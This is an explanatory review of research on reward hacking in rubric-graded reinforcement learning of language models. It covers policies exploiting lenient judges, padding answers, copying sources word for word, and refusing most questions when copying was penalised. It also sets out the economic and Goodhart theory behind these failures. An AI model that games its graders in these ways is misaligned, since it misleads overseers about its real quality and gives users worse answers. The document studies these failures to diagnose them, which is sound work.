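Mahmoud and colleagues tracked false credit throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, and set aside about a tenth as many for testing. They did one run per subject with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The four runs were otherwise identical, so differences between the two runs on a subject should come from the judge.

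Their reference judge was a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company) that had no influence on training. Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the policy's answers. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

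Averages of this kind cover all verdicts, including the many that don't change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at what the policy had recently learned. Every 25 training steps, they graded answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit that all three panel members reject:

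$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject six of them, the rate is 60%.

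| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly credited before training (share of all verdicts) | Wrongly failed before training (share of all verdicts) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
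| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were false credit. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. A more capable policy didn't change this. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate in medicine again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

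The rate is a proportion, so it can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine gains become rarer. It also counts criteria whose verdict changed by chance between two checks. The increase from 39% to 65% therefore means that by the end, about two thirds of any apparent progress existed only in the training judge's verdicts, not that the policy was gaining false credit 1.7 times as fast.

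HealthBench, which was not used in training, provided a check that doesn't depend on this measure. The medical policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. The weak judge's mistakes thus led to a decline on HealthBench that the training reward did not show.

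The panel's three members are also models. They agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they may share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if the whole panel rejects it. That is right if the unanimous rejections are correct, but if all three models read a criterion more strictly than a doctor would, the rate includes some credit that the policy deserved. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each combination of judge and subject, so we don't know how much the curves would vary between runs. The gap between the two judges is large and appears in both subjects, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but the exact percentages are less certain.

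Even the policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B usually lost to the untrained model when the panel compared answers without the rubric, which suggests that the rubrics themselves have gaps.

### Which mistakes judges make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and asked it to explain in one sentence why the training judge was wrong. They grouped these sentences into three families. The examples here are invented and use the chest-pain rubric.

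| Family | Share of false credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for aspirin advice with its exceptions, and the answer gives the advice without them. |
| The judge fills in something that the answer doesn't say | 34.6% | The criterion asks why exertion matters. The answer says "since this began during exercise, get it checked", and the judge supplies the reason. |
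| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a list of warning signs, and the answer says to watch for worrying symptoms. |

The judge's most common mistake, at 32.9% of errors, was marking a criterion with two required parts as met when the answer contained only one. In another 21.1%, the judge checked that the answer was on the right topic but did not check the specific claim.

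The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. So the policy learned to produce more of the kinds of answers that the judge had misread from the start, rather than finding new ways to exploit the judge. However, GPT-5.4 described every mistake, and its way of explaining things may have made the two judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

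In all three families, the judge fails to check details, and a longer list of criteria gives it more to check at once. Both training judges graded all of an answer's criteria in a single call, and a sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's verdict on a rule often depends on whether it sees other rules at the same time. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge gave a verdict on every rule, once with all the rules shown together and once with one rule per call. Showing the rules together shifted the verdicts by a statistically significant amount on 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules,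 depending on the model, and almost all of these shifts were towards leniency.

In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the answer says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Given only a rule against giving regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke it, but it found no violations when given the whole list of rules. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, was also one of the six models and showed the same general tendency.

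Liao and colleagues also compared the judge's overall verdict on a ruleset with its separate verdicts on the rules. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase may come from the number of rules alone, since one violation among 57 separate verdicts is enough to contradict an overall verdict of "no violation". Requiring the judge to write a verdict for every rule before its overall verdict made three of the models more consistent and two less so.

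The study doesn't show which verdicts were right, and the judges may have been too strict about single rules rather than too lenient about lists. It also had judges check whether answers broke rules, and did not train a policy. But if rubric judges behave the same way, criteria in long rubrics will distinguish less well between answers, because judges will pass answers that they would fail if they checked the criterion alone.

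The loss may also be uneven. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, including "Be concise and conversational" and "Be warm". A rubric's few criteria for brevity or tone could therefore look saturated sooner than its criteria for facts. That would fit the neglect of style described in the last section, although no one in these studies tested it in training.

### When copying is the safest answer

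In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer. Developers often use a judge to check whether the documents support each statement in the answer, and the model can easily pass by copying a passage word for word.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that when such a check served as the reward for Qwen3.5-9B, the copied share of its answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and their length fell from 74 words to 14. Sentences a model wrote itself failed the check more than three times as often as sentences it copied, so copying was the safer way to earn the reward. When two judge models compared whole answers, they did not prefer any of the policies trained with standard methods to the untrained model.

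The usual remedies caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model held copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. With a penalty on copying, the policy refused to answer most questions.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) measured how much copying reduces accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, the trained policies stated the correct answer 21% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). The damage depended on where the copied text appeared. If the policy gave its answer first and copied afterwards, the answer remained intact and the copied text only added clutter.

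A penalty meant to prevent gaming backfired here too. When Nagori added a penalty for bad formatting, the rate of word-for-word copying was 0.99, compared with 0.27 when he only cleaned up the text. Copying also made faithfulness harder to measure. A widely used automatic metric returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Its average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

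Nagori trained on easily computed measures of word overlap, which stood in for the criteria that such judges apply, rather than on the judges' verdicts. The study therefore shows that a policy can drift towards answers these judges would rate highly, but not that training on the judges themselves would have the same result. Also, a judge that approves a copied sentence hasn't misread anything, because the document does support it. The fault is in checking only whether the statements have support, and not whether they answer the question.

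### Whether averaging over many criteria helps

A rubric reward combines many verdicts, so one might expect the judge's mistakes to average out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this. If the error in each verdict is random, independent of the others and has variance $\tau^2$, the error in the reward has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

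$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria, which equals the actual number if the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. The four criteria in the chest-pain rubric have weights 5, 3, 1 and 5, so $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 196/60, or about 3.3. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, the error has a standard deviation of 0.22 for one verdict and 0.12 for the whole reward.

This is a real reduction, but in the chest-pain group the true differences between rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.079, so the errors are larger than the differences the policy should learn from. Most of the errors come from A and D, which account for 50 of the 60 units of squared weight. The answers don't differ on either criterion, so saturated and unreachable criteria like these add noise to the reward without adding information.

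A longer rubric doesn't necessarily make real differences in quality easier to distinguish from the judge's errors. If the criteria vary independently, averaging over more of them shrinks both the errors and the real differences in reward by the same factor. A longer rubric helps when the criteria rise and fall together, as ten criteria about completeness might, because the real differences then reinforce each other while the errors still partly cancel. Averaging therefore protects a quality covered by many criteria better than one covered by only one or two.

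Bhattarai and colleagues point out that averaging does not remove shared or systematic errors. It is also doubtful that errors are independent when a judge grades the whole rubric in one call, since Liao and colleagues found that the other rules on a list affect the verdict on each rule.

Developers can also average the scores of several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average did no better than the best single judge. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, the policy outperformed every policy trained with a single judge.

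Leaving out answers on which judges disagree helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges still rejected the correct answers for ten or eleven of the twelve former-state capitals, and the two policies trained on the vote refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Leaving out disputed answers would not have caught these errors, because the judges mostly agreed on them.

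## Which qualities decline while the rubric score rises?

A stronger judge gives much less false credit, but a policy trained with one can still get worse at things its rubrics barely cover. In most published runs, answers became more complete and far longer. Conciseness declined most, and relevance, accuracy and clear advice about what to do first often declined too. The size of the decline varies by subject, and in one study's writing tasks the answers improved.

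### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of decline in the medical policy they trained with their strong judge. Their panel of three stronger models compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained policy won with the rubric and the untrained model won without it.

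Neither comparison used the training judge, so its mistakes can't explain the reversal. In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers then repeated the exercise on HealthBench's prompts. The table gives the trained policy's average rating minus the untrained model's.

| Quality | Change on the medical prompts | Change on HealthBench |
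|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, all three models rated the trained policy higher on completeness and lower on accuracy, relevance and conciseness.

The rating instructions probably made these declines larger. The panel had to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and the trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. The accuracy scale also counts errors without adjusting for length. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. If an answer with one false claim is expanded to make three times as many claims, and the same share of them are false, it has three false claims and its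 rating drops from 5 to 3.

The researchers' count of claims fits this explanation. As the policy met more of a prompt's criteria during training, it made more claims (correlation 0.42) and more false ones (0.18), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.03). A patient would still read more false statements, so the lower rating reflects a real problem, though each claim may be no less reliable.

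The overall rating fell more in the runs with the weak judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about one point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Using the strong judge reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. The rubrics may account for much of the remaining decline, although the strong judge also gave some false credit.

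### What the rubrics reward

To explain the remaining decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that reward avoiding something carried 8.6%, and those that fitted neither group carried 1.1%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
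|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Performance fell only on criteria about avoiding a particular fault, such as making up the conditions for joining a programme.

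With these weights, such faults lower the total score very little. Scores on the criteria for including something rose by 14.9 percentage points, which added about 13.4 points to the total. Scores on the criteria for avoiding something fell by 2.0 percentage points, which subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the trained policy had failed every avoidance criterion, the total would have dropped by only about 4.4 points, a third of the gain from the inclusion criteria.

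The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but has to guess what faults an answer might have.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between the rubrics' composition and the decline is correlational, since they did not train a second policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more of the criteria for including something (correlation 0.53), but length had no relationship with the criteria for avoiding something.

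They note that the effects are weaker on HealthBench, where criteria for what an answer should avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. That weighting can't explain the smaller drops in the ratings above, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the panel didn't see them when rating. The prompts are a more likely reason, since the policy's answers to them grew only two thirds longer.

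### Falling scores inside a rising total

The decline is also visible inside the rubric score, if the criteria are grouped by quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts and followed each group of criteria separately. GPT-5.4 assigned every criterion to one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. The total score is then the weighted average of the dimension scores:

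$$r = \sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}}\, r_d$$

$W_d$ is the combined weight of the criteria in dimension $d$, and $r_d$ is the share of that weight that the answer earns. If communication style has 10% of the weight and falls by 20 points while every other dimension rises by 5, the total still rises by 2.5 points.

In the actual training run, the total rubric score kept rising while communication style stagnated. The dimensions that rose carried much more weight in the total than those that stagnated or fell. Xia and colleagues read samples from training and found that the policy was listing irrelevant or redundant material to meet more criteria, which made its responses longer and harder to read.

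They then picked out the criteria about conciseness, which made up 33.37% of the weight in communication style, and found that scores on these criteria fell steadily. Because the overall score for communication style stayed level, the other criteria in that dimension must have gained, on average, about half as much as the conciseness criteria lost. Any grouping of criteria can hide a decline in this way, and the researchers chose the five dimensions themselves.

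The rubrics also varied by prompt, each covering between two and five of the dimensions. If a prompt's rubric has no criteria for communication style, an answer loses no points for being confusing.

The decline in conciseness is probably real, even though the scores come from the training judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which graded all of a prompt's criteria in one call. Any undeserved credit from the judge would have hidden a decline, and average answer length grew by 38% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. The flat score for communication style is less reliable, because the judge's leniency could have changed during training.

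Chat answers ended up better overall than before training, although they lost about a third of their best gain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests, the policy started at 61.75%, peaked at 70.79%, and averaged 67.41% over the last 200 steps.

### When easy criteria replace the decisive one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a much steeper fall in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of verdicts and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's own criteria for each question, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These check whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral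 clearly.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter runs with regular checks, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The trained policy answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

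According to the study, this happens because a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In the chest-pain rubric, explaining why exertion matters in every answer instead of half of them would add 0.5 points on average. Giving correct aspirin advice in one answer out of ten would add the same amount. The first gain is easier because the policy already writes the one-sentence explanation half the time, whereas it has not yet shown the knowledge that the aspirin advice requires.

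This describes what the reward encourages but doesn't prove what training will do. A policy could in principle earn the easy points and keep the important advice. But in the study's edits to untrained answers, deleting that advice barely lowered the score, so the reward gives a policy little incentive to keep it. Often the advice is still in the answer but is hard to find.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main evaluator, 19.3 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) according to GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 points according to Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The share of all the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to 44–46% afterwards. The training judge may have been lenient in the same way, so this study separates the rubric's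 faults from the judge's less cleanly than Mahmoud and colleagues do.

Length is the most obvious possible cause of the decline in appropriateness, since the trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test shows that removing part of the extra length doesn't help, but not whether matching the untrained model's length would.

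To compare subjects, the researchers trained a separate policy for each and scored answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria. The criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the person's circumstances, avoids redundant material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. Two judges also compared answers from before and after training without using a rubric.

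| Subject | Score before training | Change | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

Answers got worse on every measure only in medicine. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower score. The preference results exclude ties and cases where a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

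In science, the trained policy gave more complete answers, but the judges disagreed about whether the extra material was worth its length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that it was, and GPT-5.6-luna judged that it was not. On the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, the trained policy passed the redundancy criterion at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. The fuller answer might suit a researcher but not a parent with a feverish baby.

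The researchers attribute the differences between subjects to what each rubric rewards. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, with no reliable gain in writing or science. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in every subject, by between 10.8 points (science) and 22.7 (medicine). This second result fits the steep fall in medicine but not the improvement in writing, where extra material raised the reward by 18.9 points. The researchers do not explain the improvement in writing. They also note that the science rubrics differed in form from the others, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

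### A study that found no decline

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report a run with no visible harm. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, using the share of criteria met, weighted equally, as the reward. On held-out prompts, the policy's score rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

The researchers looked for answers that appeared to meet criteria without actually meeting them, and for answers that exploited a judge's known biases, such as a preference for length. They compared a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic loss of quality.

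This reward was also a plain sum, so adding up verdicts does not always cause obvious damage. Three differences from the other studies might explain the result.

Experts in each field wrote these rubrics, and a second expert reviewed them. Each rubric's author restated what the user wanted and why before writing any criteria, then tested each criterion on the judge by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed and checking that the judge's verdict changed too. The medical and chat rubrics in the other three studies came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The evidence of decline therefore comes largely from one source of rubrics, whose faults may not be typical.

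But authorship can't be the whole explanation. The writing policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and it improved.

Which qualities decline may depend on the task. Of the prompts that Mehta and colleagues used, 39% were for business writing and 22% were for scheduling. Such prompts set out many requirements in detail, so an answer that meets more of the criteria is usually closer to what the user asked for. A parent who writes "My baby has a fever" lists no requirements, so a rubric with 30 criteria for the answer mostly contains things the parent did not request. The improvement in writing also suggests that the task matters, although conciseness declined on the chat prompts that Xia and colleagues used.

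Mehta and colleagues give no figures for their inspection, and they report no measurements of length or comparisons by judges who did not use the rubric. They ran the training once. But they do report that scores rose on two outside benchmarks of instruction following, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

Gains on outside benchmarks offer only limited reassurance. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, but the panel preferred the untrained model when it compared answers without the rubric. The two instruction-following benchmarks are a stricter test in one respect. They count only whole tasks passed, so a policy that merely met more easy criteria at the expense of hard ones would have gained little.

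Readers comparing answers side by side would probably have noticed if the answers had become four times as long, so they are unlikely to have missed a collapse like the one in medicine, but they could have missed a smaller loss of conciseness or relevance. The small training set may also have limited how far the policy drifted.

### Omitted, thinly weighted or outbid

A quality can decline because the rubric omits it, gives it too little weight, or includes other criteria that are easier to meet. The chest-pain rubric shows how these cases differ.

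No criterion in the rubric mentions brevity, so if longer answers tend to meet more criteria, training makes answers longer. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that most methods against reward hacking act during training and don't fix such gaps in the rubric.

If the rubric's author added a one-point criterion for brevity, an answer that gave up brevity to include the warning signs, which are worth three points, would still score two points higher. It would score lower only if brevity were worth more than three points.

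The policy never gives correct aspirin advice, even though this has the joint highest weight in the rubric, and instead earns points from criteria that are easier to meet. Increasing the criterion's weight wouldn't help as long as the policy can't meet it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes medical runs that help distinguish these cases. In one, the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which were 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, compared with 26.0 before the change, so underweighting the critical criteria is unlikely to be the main problem.

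In another experiment, they added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, so part of the decline came from the lack of such a criterion. When they instead kept the original wording but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness rose to 34.9. That suggests that points from easy criteria had also been making up for failures on hard ones. Each change recovered just under a third of the decline.

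The added criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extra material. The training judge marked this criterion unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Padding those answers with rubric terms raised the share to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

Science also looks more like a case of omission. In the 100 prompts per run that the researchers examined most closely, the policy dealt with the main request slightly more often after training, but its pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points on redundancy and by 14 to 18 points on suiting the person's circumstances. The trained policy added material to its answers that the rubric did not discourage.

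The same quality can fall into different categories on different prompts. In the chat data that Xia and colleagues used, conciseness criteria carry little of the total weight in some rubrics, and rubrics that cover only two dimensions may not mention it.

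## Is this the same failure as over-optimising any other proxy?

Optimising other proxies caused similar declines before rubrics were used. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Rubric training resembles earlier cases in two ways. The judge's errors can make quality rise and then fall, as researchers measured with learned reward models, and a rubric that omits some qualities can lead the model to neglect them, as economists described with unmeasured tasks in workplaces. But a criterion adds no further reward once an answer meets it, whereas a learned reward model's score can keep rising. A quality that the rubric omits also need not decline if it doesn't compete with the qualities that the rubric rewards.

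### A gold score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in learned reward models. Paying people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy.

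The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. To calculate the KL divergence, one samples answers from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. A larger $\beta$ means an earlier peak, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. If the formula still holds that far out, the gold score is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

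Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the expected gold reward by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

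*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, and the formula fits them too. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller gain.

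Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers. This leaves out a constant for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 41%. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimising. The limit itself levels off rather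 than falling, so a decline needs some further cause, such as the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

Rubric runs can show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* graded an evaluation set every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge's score rose, peaked and declined while the training judge's score kept improving. The paper argues that judge bias alone can't explain this, because it would shift the curve by a constant rather than bend it downwards. This is true of a constant bias, but if one judge favours long answers more than the other does, the gap between their scores will grow as answers get longer, so the decline doesn't show which judge is right.

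These curves plot scores against training steps rather than KL divergence, so they match the shape that Gao and colleagues found but don't test their formula. Gao and colleagues' experiments also cover only part of the rubric problem. Their proxy differs from the gold reward much as a training judge differs from a better judge with the same rubric. They acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want. A rubric that omits brevity creates that kind of difference. The closest theory for it comes from economics.

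### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could reward results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

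Their analysis of a building contractor shows how this can happen. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on the total attention given to the job, so attention to detail and attention to speed are equally tiring.
- The contractor willingly does a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.
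- The job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention.

Now suppose the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time. Attention to speed and attention to detail take the contractor the same effort, but only speed earns money. The contractor therefore moves all attention to speed, and the job becomes worthless. Any positive bonus has this effect, so a fixed wage is best. This holds even if speed is measured perfectly and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

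The result is less extreme if the two kinds of work are only partly in competition. If measurement is free of error and the contractor does some of both, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is

$$v_m - k\,v_u$$

Here $v_m$ and $v_u$ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and $k$ is the amount of unmeasured work the contractor drops for each extra unit of measured work. When both values are 1, the best reward is 1 if the two kinds of work don't affect each other ($k = 0$). It falls to 0.5 if each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work ($k = 0.5$), and it exceeds 1 if doing one makes the other easier ($k < 0$).

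A language model has no wages and doesn't get tired, so "effort" must stand for something limited in its answers, such as their length or the reader's attention. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to skip training on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, judges who did not see the rubric usually preferred answers from the model without that training.

### What happens to a quality that the proxy omits

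*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimises an incomplete objective. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but a shared constraint limits how much of them they can have at once. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes.

They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute has reached its lowest possible level. If one had not, the system could still score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not have converged.

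Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, and none can fall below zero. If each starts at 5, total value is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero. The objective rises by 41%, but total value falls by 29%.

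An omitted attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so reaching it isn't always a disaster. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and each further gain in the included attributes is worth less, or takes more to achieve, than the last. They also show that the proxy becomes safe to optimise if the system can hold the omitted attributes fixed.

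These results describe the end point of unrestricted optimisation. A training run stops long before that, and its policy starts from a model that already writes reasonably concise and relevant answers. The theorem therefore predicts which way an omitted quality will move if it competes with the others, but not how far it will have moved after 300 steps.

### Two qualities and ten units of effort

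A quality can also suffer when the rubric includes it but gives it too little weight. Suppose a policy divides ten units of effort between coverage, $c$, and care, $a$. The true value of an answer is $\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{a}$, so both qualities matter equally and each has diminishing returns. The rubric reward is $0.9\sqrt{c} + 0.1\sqrt{a}$, and the judge makes no errors.

| Effort on coverage | Effort on care | Rubric score | True value |
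|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.56 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.69 | 4.24 |
| 9.88 | 0.12 | 2.86 | 3.49 |

The last row shows the division of effort with the highest rubric score. Moving there from an even split raises the score by 28% and lowers the true value by 22%. At that point, a tiny amount of extra effort on care would add nine times as much true value as the same amount on coverage. A whole extra unit on care would add only about 4.6 times as much as a unit on coverage, because the returns to care diminish quickly when so little effort has gone into it.

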